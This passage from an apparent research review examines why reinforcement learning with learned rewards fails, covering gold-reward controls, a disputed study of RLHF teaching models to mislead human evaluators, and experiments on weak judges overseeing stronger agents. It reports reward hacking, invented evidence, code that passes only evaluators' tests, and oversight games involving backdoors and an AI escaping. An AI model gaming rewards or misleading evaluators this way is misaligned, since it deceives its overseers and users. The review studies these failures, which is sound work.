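Luo and colleagues would have missed the effect if they had compared only success rates, which differed by 3.7 points, a gap that chance could explain. Wrong-drawer failures differed by 9.2 points, with a margin of 3.8. Most failures make little progress and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores higher. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with higher-scoring behavior, including opening the wrong drawer. Robometer's overall accuracy hid this weakness. It scored a success above a failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

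The researchers edited the images to put every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place, then had Robometer score the attempt again. This changed the inputs but not the reward model. The original images already showed which drawer was open, but Robometer had failed to use that information.

Controls with uninformative rewards are also useful, because some Qwen language models improve at mathematics even when the reward is random. A gain after training therefore does not show that the model learned anything from the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) compared an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four copies trained on mathematics problems, changing only the reward between training runs.

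| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH-500 test |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Judge adjusted to give accurate probabilities | 76.8% |
| Answer key (true reward) | 76.9% |

The judges, which never saw the correct answers, were built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. On this evidence, the adjusted judge was as good a reward as the answer key. But when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the agent trained with the judge scored 74.1% and the agent trained with the answer key scored 75.3%. The difference is within the margin of error, but the judge had also become overconfident, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when 17% were. A reward that passes a gold-reward control on ordinary tasks may still be too weak for hard ones.

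### Chance and double changes

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only one agent per reward. Their margins of error account for the choice of test problems but not for random variation between training runs. Even testing the same agent twice gave different scores, 74.9% and 73.9%.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating one training recipe, changing only the random seed, and using the resulting spread as the control for every other comparison. The variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance. When both are included, the margin of error for a single run is about 1.7 times as wide as the usual one, which counts only sampling variance.

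If σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs and δ is the difference the developer wants to detect, a standard calculation gives

runs needed for each condition ≈ 16 · (σ/δ)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a 5-point difference takes 16 runs for each condition, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference 100. Few projects can afford this. Ibarz and colleagues had one run per game with the full set of human labels, and with two runs per policy Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, could place a small model's gain from the true reward on school mathematics only between −1.5 and 5.9 points.

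Swaps also tend to change more than the part being swapped. In the game Seaquest, the agent trained on simulated labels scored 500 and the one trained on the true reward scored 12,400, but this gap doesn't by itself show that the reward model was poor. Ibarz and colleagues had also hidden the ends of games from their agents and replaced them with a small penalty. The submarine gained more by staying down and shooting than it lost by running out of air, so it never learned to surface. The true-reward scores also came from each agent's best stretch of training, while the others came from the end. Ibarz and colleagues warn that the comparison is unequal, since their labels covered less than 1% of what the agent did.

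Other swaps have similar side effects. A larger reward model may bring outside knowledge, and the true reward may be sparser than the learned one. The developer can limit some of these effects by putting all rewards on the same scale, and by training a reward model on true labels for the same pairs that the supervisor labelled, so that only the labels change.

### An order for the tests

Since training runs are expensive and noisy, they should come after the checks that cost little.

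1. Check the code and the logs. Rewards must reach the agent and differ between its answers. *What Broke & Why* traces most runs that "don't work" to the data, the reward, the evaluation, the links between software components, the infrastructure or the settings, and almost never to the learning algorithm.
2. Have the reward model score faulty answers and corrected versions of them, and show the same pairs to the supervisor.
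3. Repeat the failed run at least twice to see how much results vary by chance.
4. Run a gold-reward control. If the agent still fails, prepare it better or add easier tasks before going back to the reward.
5. If the control succeeds, change the part that the pairs implicated. Where the supervisor missed the errors, have an expert relabel her pairs. Where she caught them, give the reward model everything she saw, then add labels on the agent's recent output, then try a larger model. Score the pairs again after each change, and train an agent only when the count improves.
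6. If anyone will reuse the reward model, train a new agent on it.

Suppose the summariser makes mistakes with figures. The developer builds a set of reports from a database, so that a program can check every figure in a summary. The share of the agent's summaries with no wrong figures rises from 30% before training to 34% after. The numbers in this example are invented.

The code works and the rewards vary. The reward model scores the corrected summary higher in 52 of 100 pairs, no better than guessing. The supervisor, who has read these reports in full, picks it in 88 of them. Her labels contain the information needed to tell the summaries apart, so the developer suspects the reward model. Two repeats of the failed run give 31% and 37%, for an average of 34%.

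Three gold-reward runs, which use the program's verdict as the reward, score 62%, 65% and 68%. The agent can therefore learn much of the task, and a better reward could add about 31 points. With three runs per condition and this much variation, the margin of error on a difference between conditions is about 7 points.

The developer now compares what the supervisor and the reward model receive, and finds that the software cuts off every report after ten pages before passing it to the reward model. Most of the figures are on later pages. A reward model of the same size, trained on the same labels but given the whole report, scores the corrected summary higher in 83 pairs. Three agents trained with this reward model reach 55%, 58% and 61%.

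The fuller inputs add 24 points. The remaining 7-point gap between these agents and the gold-reward runs is about as large as chance could produce, and finding its cause would probably take more runs than the gap justifies. Fixing the 35% of summaries that fail even with the true reward requires improving the agent.

By this report's definitions, this was mainly a signal failure, even though the supervisor's verdicts were good, because no reward model could have checked figures on pages it never received. The test with pairs had suggested that the reward model was at fault. If the developer had then bought a larger one, the count would have stayed near 52, and the developer might have blamed the labels next.

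### Tasks without a true reward

The gold-reward run in this example was possible because a program could check the figures. Most of the experiments above similarly depended on a game score, a simulator or an answer key. Developers rarely have one of these for tasks that need a reward model, so they usually can't run this control on them.

A developer can build a stand-in, as with the reports made from a database, or pay an expert to judge a small sample. Both have limits. A program that checks reports against the database would detect a wrong figure, but not a summary that omits the most important figure and quotes the rest correctly. If the expert misses the same errors as the supervisor, the control and the original run will agree because both were judged with those errors overlooked.

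The Atari results may also overstate how well human labelling works, because labellers could see most of what mattered in a clip lasting under two seconds. The game Q*bert was a partial exception. Agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on human labels never got past its first level, possibly because short clips of it are confusing to watch. The researchers could measure that failure only because the game has a built-in score.

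## A disputed case: does human feedback teach models to mislead?

People sometimes approve a wrong answer because it is convincing, so an agent trained on their approval could learn to convince them more often without being right more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in a study with human evaluators. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A reanalysis at the same conference a year later traced much of the paper's result on its reading task to text that was missing from training.

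### The original experiments

In the reading task, the policy received a passage, about 5,000 tokens on average, and a question about it with two possible answers. It had to choose one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average). Both tasks therefore have a true reward, which Wen and colleagues used to check the results.

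They trained policies with three rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained on 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about such passages, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Another was trained on 38,716 general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

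People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 reading evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The 10 programming evaluators, all students, had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
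| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per experiment. The standard error of each change is therefore about 7 points, so rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be chance, but the 6-point gain in approval could be.

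The evaluators tried just as hard with the trained policies. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. The trained reading policy was better at inventing evidence, including statistics. One program from the trained programming policy passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also ran a gold-reward control. Correctness rose, and the control policies, when wrong, misled evaluators far less often. Wen and colleagues concluded that their training code worked and that the flawed rewards had taught the other policies to exploit human weaknesses.

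### Text missing from training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this work. When Chandna and colleagues retrained the reading policy, it gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. This made Chandna and colleagues suspicious, so they went through the code.

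Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The policy received only the beginning of the story, cut to fit a limit of 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that the shortened stories did not contain enough to settle 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. Its assessment is probably reliable, because it answered over 90% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

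A policy that got every answerable validation question right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. If the gold-reward control used the same shortened stories, it had roughly the same ceiling. In that case, the control could show that the training code could raise correctness, but not how much an agent could have learned from the full stories.

Chandna and colleagues write that the paper does not mention these omissions. An appendix table does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of the story, so a reader could easily have assumed the table was abbreviated.

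The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, but they did not retrain that policy.

### The corrected run and the ablation

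Chandna and colleagues first used approximately the original set-up to reproduce the pattern on the reading task with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2, whose context window was too short for a story of average length, with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts to make the policy reason before it answered and to show the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word.

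Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The training curves show a larger rise, from 36% to 70%. But 36% is worse than guessing between two answers, and some early responses ran out of space before giving an answer, so part of that rise probably came from the model learning to finish its responses.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they ran an ablation, a repeat with one component removed. As in the original, they withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, but they kept the newer model and the new prompts.

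| | Llama 2, original prompts | Llama 3.1, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Story withheld from the reward model and cut for the policy | About 52% → 50%, with reward hacking | Close to chance, without reward hacking |
| Full story for both | Not run | 49% → 72%, without reward hacking |

The two runs with Llama 3.1 differ only in the text supplied, so the missing text explains why the policy hardly learned to answer correctly. It may also have been necessary for the reward hacking, but it was not sufficient, because the hacking had already disappeared while the text was still missing. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have stopped the hacking, and Chandna and colleagues did not test them separately. In their summary, they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, which goes further than their ablation allows.

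Training Llama 2, or a similar model with a long enough context window, on full stories would settle this. Chandna and colleagues doubt that it would hack the reward to the same extent, because it could gain so much by answering truthfully.

Chandna and colleagues also use "without reward hacking" in a narrow sense, counting a run as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. Under this report's wider definition, a rising reward with stalled accuracy is enough, and the human study had a similar result, with approval rising while correctness hardly moved. A policy whose accuracy stays near 50% may still be learning to argue more persuasively. Testing whether it misleads people requires human participants, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also reran only one of the three experiments, partly because each run occupied eight GPUs for about three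 days.

### The original team's reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the limited information part of the design. The team argues that a person with a few minutes cannot check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article simulates realistic supervision. It adds that popular training software often truncates inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. The team never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. It therefore still calls the effect unintended, but accepts that intention is a matter of degree.

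Hurried readers do lose much of the benefit of having a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a set of questions from the same dataset that readers mostly got wrong when given 45 seconds, while readers without a time limit got 89% of them right. Casper and colleagues similarly note that too little time or attention can have the same effect as partial observability, in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

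But the evaluators in the study had the passage. In three minutes, they could read about a fifth of it at an ordinary pace or look up a quotation. The reward models had none of it, so they couldn't check anything. A closer simulation would have given the reward model the passage and trained it on the verdicts of hurried readers, so that it learned their mistakes.

The team also points to earlier experiments, including those of Khan and colleagues, in which the judges could not read the story. Those judges had two kinds of help that the reward models lacked. Software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judges could question the model advising them. Without a check on quotations, an invented quotation can receive as much reward as a real one. Human judges were right 78% of the time with one such adviser, which argued for a right or a wrong answer equally often, compared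 with 60% when they had only the question and the answers.

But the same experiments give the original claim some support. When Khan and colleagues selected the adviser's arguments for persuasiveness, a language-model judge became less accurate, even with the quotations checked. The experiments used no reinforcement learning, so a fault in training code cannot explain that result.

The reanalysis therefore weakens the reading evidence a good deal and the programming evidence only a little. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products optimised on user feedback. But they dispute that the reading experiment shows how strong the effect is under ordinary RLHF. Researchers still cite the original finding without this qualification. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*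 (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) does so in its review of earlier work.

### Missing input as a borderline case

Withholding the story from the reward model caused a signal failure, and a more capable reward model would hardly have helped. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a language-model judge that saw only the question and the answers was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When it also saw the story, it was right 92.5% of the time.

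Cutting the story for the policy also caused an optimisation failure, because an agent whose input lacks the answer will often be wrong even if the true reward scores it. Shortening the text therefore caused two kinds of failure, and replacing only the reward would have fixed only one.

The case is borderline because the human feedback may have been good enough. A reward model trained on general preferences could guide the policy to 72% once its input included the story. The developer needed to change the text in the prompt rather than find better evaluators, much as the summariser's developer needed to stop the software from cutting off reports after ten pages. Anyone who took the original result at face value might have started by replacing the evaluators.

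The task-specific reward model is a harder case because the people who labelled its training data had not read the stories either. Adding the story to its input would let it check an argument against the text, but some of its labels would still favour persuasive but wrong arguments. Nobody has tested whether it would learn to score those arguments correctly anyway.

In the programming experiment, the feedback itself was flawed. A program that passed the two simplest tests received the full reward whether or not it passed the others, so nothing in those results would have trained a reward model to score it lower for failing them. The fix is to run more tests, and correctness rose in the control that used all of them.

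### What a "fundamental" limit holds fixed

Casper and colleagues classify partial observability as a tractable problem and the fact that people can be misled as a fundamental one. The reading evaluators' mistakes could fall into either category. If an hour of reading would have let them catch the false arguments, the problem was their limited view of the passage; otherwise, it was their judgement. Wen and colleagues gave every reading evaluator the same three minutes, so their results cannot distinguish the two. They acknowledge that they did not compare more and less capable evaluators.

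Other evidence suggests that giving evaluators more time is not always enough. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checked a model's summaries of passages with no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors. This result is more worrying for the summariser's developer than the reading experiment, because the evaluators already had the text and adding it to anyone's input would change nothing.

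Whether a limit counts as fundamental therefore depends on what stays fixed. A larger reward model could not have repaired the reading experiment if its inputs stayed the same, but with a newer model, supplying the story raised accuracy by more than 20 points. The original team's point about truncation concerns the resources needed for long inputs, and such limits change. Llama 2 could take in 4,096 tokens, while Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000. The stronger claim that human feedback cannot teach the task at all would require evidence that evaluators still prefer the wrong answers when they have the full text, enough time and help with checking it.

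## What limits a weak judge: its own ability or its distance from the agent

A judge can have the full text and plenty of time and still be less capable than the agent it scores. Researchers explain its limits either by how its ability compares with the agent's (the gap account) or by its ability alone (the judge account).

The two accounts differ on how well a fixed judge works as agents improve. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the wrong figures in the summariser's work. On the gap account, that share falls as the summariser gets better, so each new agent needs a better judge. On the judge account, the share stays near 90%, so a good enough judge remains useful for better agents.

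Kenton and colleagues state the gap account when they write that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They also found that an even weaker judge led to faster hacking. Both the ability account and the gap account predict this result, because a weaker judge has less ability and is also further behind the agent. Separating the two accounts requires a crossed experiment, which pairs several agents with several judges so that some pairs share a judge and others have a similar gap.

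### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model has a rating in each role, on the Elo scale that chess uses:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. A player with a lead of 400 points wins about 91% of the time.

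A model's rating at the game depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They assume that the game rating is flat for models too weak to play, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off once a model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of the line can differ between the two roles, and each account corresponds to a particular pair of slopes. In the table below, the two players are evenly matched when both have a general ability of 1,200.

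| Points of game rating per point of general ability | Guard 1,200, Houdini 1,200 | Guard 1,200, Houdini 1,600 | Guard 1,600, Houdini 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1, Houdini 1 (gap account) | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| Guard 1, Houdini 0 (judge account) | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| Guard 0, Houdini 1 (only the agent matters) | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and fitted the slopes. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

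| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one killer among six players | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Houdinis improve steeply, Guards slightly | 10.0% |
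| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

Wang cites this work in support of the gap account, but the slopes for Debate and Wargames fit the judge account better. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better because they produced working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from less capable models.

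The success rates are less informative than the slopes. A judge who tossed a coin would be right in 50% of debates, so 51.7% is close to no oversight. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The Houdinis were also prompted rather than trained against a Guard, and in reinforcement learning an agent finds a judge's errors through such training.

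The estimates assume that the developer can use a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the slopes are equal, a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and the final agent is 800 points ahead of the first Guard. Direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 50% of the time, and both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps give the highest overall success rate, 33%. A chain shortens the distance at each step, so it helps only if distance matters. If Houdinis play equally well whatever their general ability, a slightly stronger model is as hard for the first Guard to oversee as the final agent, and Engels and colleagues show that one step is then best.

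### Two agents and eight judges

Wang (October 2026) tested the accounts by training agents on grade-school mathematics problems. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After some training on worked solutions, the smaller agent solved 33% of 200 test problems and the larger solved 61%. The judges were eight models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and they did not change during training. Wang trained 12 of the possible agent-judge pairs, with two to four runs each.

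The judge saw the problem and the agent's solution, but not the correct answer, and said whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". A judge that could solve every problem could have scored these solutions correctly, so the judges' mistakes were reward-model failures.

Wang measured hacking by the wrong answers that a judge accepts. Before training, he set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. Suppose it also accepted 20% of wrong answers at that point and later accepted 60%. The fooled fraction is then

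h = (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5

which means that the judge is halfway to accepting every wrong answer. The depth of hacking is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Judge accuracy is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, using answers the agent wrote before training.

| Judge | Judge accuracy, 0.5B agent | Depth | Agent's test score at step 150 (33% at start) | Judge accuracy, 1.5B agent | Depth | Agent's test score at step 150 (61% at start) |
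|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9% | 0.677 | 0.97 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25% | 0.808 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% | 0.873 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11% | 0.697 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30% | | | |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2% | | | |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21% | | | |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | | | | 0.702 | 0.98 | 47% |

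The judges came to accept more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance rates. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller agent's test answers rose from 57% to 91%. Yet the average test score never rose by more than 4 points in any combination. The accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the agent correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Of 220 such answers Wang examined, 127 had a wrong plan and 54 had an arithmetic slip.

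Hacking was shallower with more accurate judges. The rank correlation between judge accuracy and hacking depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Wang measured how far the judge was ahead of the agent by subtracting the log-odds of the agent's test score from the log-odds of the judge's accuracy. The correlation between this gap and depth was only −0.30, with an interval that includes zero.

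Wang had also chosen two pairs of combinations in advance for a direct comparison. The first pair was:

| | Judge's lead | Steps until h reached 0.3 | Steps until h reached 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B agent, 3B Qwen judge | 2.40 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B agent, 7B Qwen judge | 1.49 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |

The agent exploited the judge with the larger lead over the agent 3.5 times sooner at the 0.5 threshold and 2.6 times sooner at 0.3, but the gap account predicts that this judge should resist exploitation at least as long as the other. The figure at 0.3 is more reliable, because h levelled off just below 0.5 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. The other pair showed the same pattern less strongly.

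Comparisons of the two agents under the same judge are also evidence against the gap account, which predicts deeper hacking by the more capable agent. Four judges trained both agents. With three of them, the larger agent's hacking was slightly or clearly shallower. With the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, both agents hacked equally deeply once Wang corrected for right answers that his scoring program had misread.

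Still, the experiment does not settle the question. The correlations with judge accuracy and with the gap differ by 0.38, but the interval for the difference extends to zero. That interval is also too narrow, because it treats the 12 combinations as independent although they share judges and agents. The experiment also did not test an agent that started well ahead of its judge, the case that matters most for oversight. Even the only judge smaller than its agent, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the test problems, compared with the agent's 61%. Finally, the judges answered without reasoning first, and training had no KL penalty.

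Judge accuracy does not fully explain the differences between judges either. Qwen3 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama were almost equally accurate on the larger agent's starting answers, but h reached 0.3 after 18 steps with Qwen3 and after 34 with Llama. Among judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, depth for the smaller agent ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 depending on the family.

### One flat curve, two explanations

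Neither agent's test score changed after training with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. To check whether the judge was the cause, Wang repeated the training twice for each agent with the correct answers as the reward, then tested the resulting agents on 500 problems.

Trained on the true reward, the larger agent gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). It could learn from this training recipe, so its flat score under the judge was due to the judge's reward. The smaller agent gained 2.2 points in 150 steps, which could be due to chance. A perfect judge would probably have left its score about as flat, so its lack of progress looks like an optimisation failure. However, its two runs differed widely (−0.8 and 5.2 points), and longer training might have helped.

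The weaker judges lowered scores, but they do not explain why the smaller agent failed to improve. Its test score stayed at about 32% even in the control with the true (gold) reward, and fell to 2% with the smallest OLMo judge.

The training logs would also have misled a developer. During training with the 7-billion-parameter judge, the smaller agent's share of correct answers rose from 23% to 47%, which looks like learning. But agents sample their words partly at random during training, to explore, and always choose the most probable word on the test. Training mostly made the sampled answers more like the most probable ones. Wang confirmed this after 50 steps in four combinations. In one, the sampled answers had improved by 23 points and the most probable ones by 3.5, which is within the margin of error. The true reward had the same effect early in training, so the rise was not a sign of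 hacking.

### More capable agents with the same judge

In Wang's table, all four judges that scored both agents were less accurate on the larger agent's answers. This suggests that a judge's accuracy depends on whose answers it reads, contrary to the view that only the judge's own ability limits its accuracy.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this on a larger scale, without training any agents. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers. Judges recognised most correct answers, whichever model wrote them, but missed more errors by stronger models. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 17% of those from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while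 strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, which is harder to notice.

The judge's ability also mattered, but more in some cases than in others. Judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest mathematics problems, their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was little more useful for filtering out errors than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That result doesn't fit either explanation well, since a more capable judge should have helped under both.

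A judge that misses more errors provides a worse reward, even if the agent makes fewer errors. Suppose two judges each accept 95% of correct answers, but one accepts 32% of a weak agent's wrong answers and the other accepts 83% of a strong agent's. The first judge is 63 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, while the second is only 12 points more likely. If the weak agent is right 50% of the time and the strong agent 90%, about 25% of the weak agent's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 9% of the strong agent's. The strong agent's accepted answers are therefore more reliable, even though it can learn less from its judge.

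*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for weak judges. It had three models attempt open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then check their own solutions step by step. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, so a judge may not need to match the agent's ability. But a judge that approved every step would be right about every step the agent wrote correctly, so only accuracy above the agent's share of correct steps is evidence of skill.

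Training experiments with one judge and several agents give mixed results. Raychev and colleagues trained agents of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using 4-billion-parameter judges. With a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the two smallest agents' stories were still improving near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter agent peaked at about step 320 and the largest at about step 130. The gap account predicts this early decline. With a judge that gave its verdict directly, larger agents did better. The 8-billion-parameter agent, twice the judge's size, earned the highest rating of any combination in the study. The gold model that supplied these ratings also gave direct verdicts, so it may have had the same biases as that judge.

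*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no effect of the agent's size on the pace of hacking. It trained Qwen2.5 agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini to check their medical answers against lists of criteria. As training went on, GPT-4o-mini marked more criteria as met. A panel of reference judges rejected a growing share of these new marks, and that share grew at a comparable rate for all three agents. The larger agents also ended with higher scores from the panel.

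Stronger agents sometimes hack less. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a set of visible tests and then runs hidden ones. Weak and strong agents pass nearly all the visible tests, but strong agents pass more of the hidden ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models trained with the same reward, though a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked 11.9% of the time under the most favourable conditions. A capable agent can often earn the reward by doing the task properly when a weak agent cannot, which may offset its greater ability to find a judge's errors. A study that compares only two or three sizes of agent could also miss a threshold above which hacking rises sharply. Wang cites work by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes with a sudden jump.

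### Where the weak model is unsure

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, separate the weak model's own error from its disagreement with the strong one. They train a weak model on human preferences, have it label new pairs of answers, and train a strong model on those labels. Risk is a model's average squared error against the true reward, and disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' scores. Both are averages over answers the weak model would write. They prove that

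risk(strong) ≤ (√risk(weak) + √disagreement)²

The weak model's risk has four parts:

risk(weak) = bias² + Var(weak score) + Var(true reward) − 2·Cov(true reward, weak score)

The covariance is large when the weak model's scores rise and fall with the true reward. A weak model can therefore be right on average and still be a poor supervisor. For example, if both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the risk is 1 even with no bias.

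The first formula gives only the worst case, and disagreement can also lower the strong model's risk. Suppose the weak model's risk is 0.04 and the disagreement between the two models is 0.01. The strong model's risk could be as high as 0.09 if it departs from the weak model in the wrong direction, or as low as 0.01 if it corrects the weak model's errors. The size of the disagreement doesn't show which has happened.

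Osooli and colleagues then looked for errors that the weak model would be unlikely to catch by measuring the share of the strong model's errors in which the strong model was confident and the weak model was unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure does not require intent to deceive. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across four training methods and two datasets. Its rank correlation was 0.93 with the variance of the strong model's scores and 0.60 with the covariance between the two models' scores.

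Osooli and colleagues describe this result as exploratory because it rests on only eight settings. Part of the correlation follows from the definition, since a model whose confidence stays near 50% cannot make a confident error. The comparison between datasets is more informative. When the strong model was trained by reinforcement learning, training the weak model the same way instead of by imitation raised the share from 1.9% to 45.7% on one dataset and lowered it from 16.2% to 7.3% on the other. Where a weak model is uncertain may therefore matter as well as how accurate it is overall. All the models came from the Llama family, and most of the data concerned harmless behaviour.

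### The experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would train every agent in a range of abilities with every judge in a similar range, so that about half the agents start ahead of their judges. It would then fit

depth of hacking = c + a · (judge's ability) + b · (agent's ability)

with both abilities measured as log-odds of solving the same problems unaided. Better judges should reduce hacking, so a should be negative. The judge account predicts that b is zero. The gap account predicts that b is as large as a but positive, so that raising both abilities equally changes nothing.

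Five agents and five judges would make 25 combinations, and training each combination four times would take 100 runs. The tasks need checkable answers and must be hard enough that even the best agent has room to improve, such as difficult mathematics or programming problems for current models. The judges should reason before they answer, since Raychev and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's format can change the outcome. A second family of judges would show whether a result depends on agents and judges sharing habits.

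Model size is a poor way to vary ability, because larger models also differ in what they know and how fast they learn. The researchers could instead train one model on the true reward, save copies along the way, and use them as the starting agents. They could vary a judge's ability by allowing it more or less reasoning. Following a single agent as it overtakes its judge would not be enough, because the agent also has more time to find the judge's errors as training continues.

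Each agent would need its own control run with the true reward, as Wang's smaller agent shows. The researchers could then report how much of that run's gain the agent achieves with each judge, and leave out agents that gain nothing from the true reward. They should also test each judge throughout training on both a fixed set of answers and the agent's latest ones. If accuracy fell only on the latest answers, the agent would be shifting toward answers that the judge scores wrongly.

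The effect of the agent's ability might also change once the agent becomes more capable than the judge. In that case, b would be near zero for pairs in which the judge is more capable and positive for the rest. Wang's results would then be correct for the pairs he tested but falsely reassuring about stronger agents.

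## Giving a weak judge help

A developer whose judge cannot keep up with the agent can give the judge help instead of replacing it, usually from a model about as capable as the agent. Suppose an assistant looked up every figure in a summary and printed the source table beside it. The supervisor who never opens the appendix would start to reject summaries that misquote the tables, and the apparent limit of her feedback would disappear.

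### Why help might work

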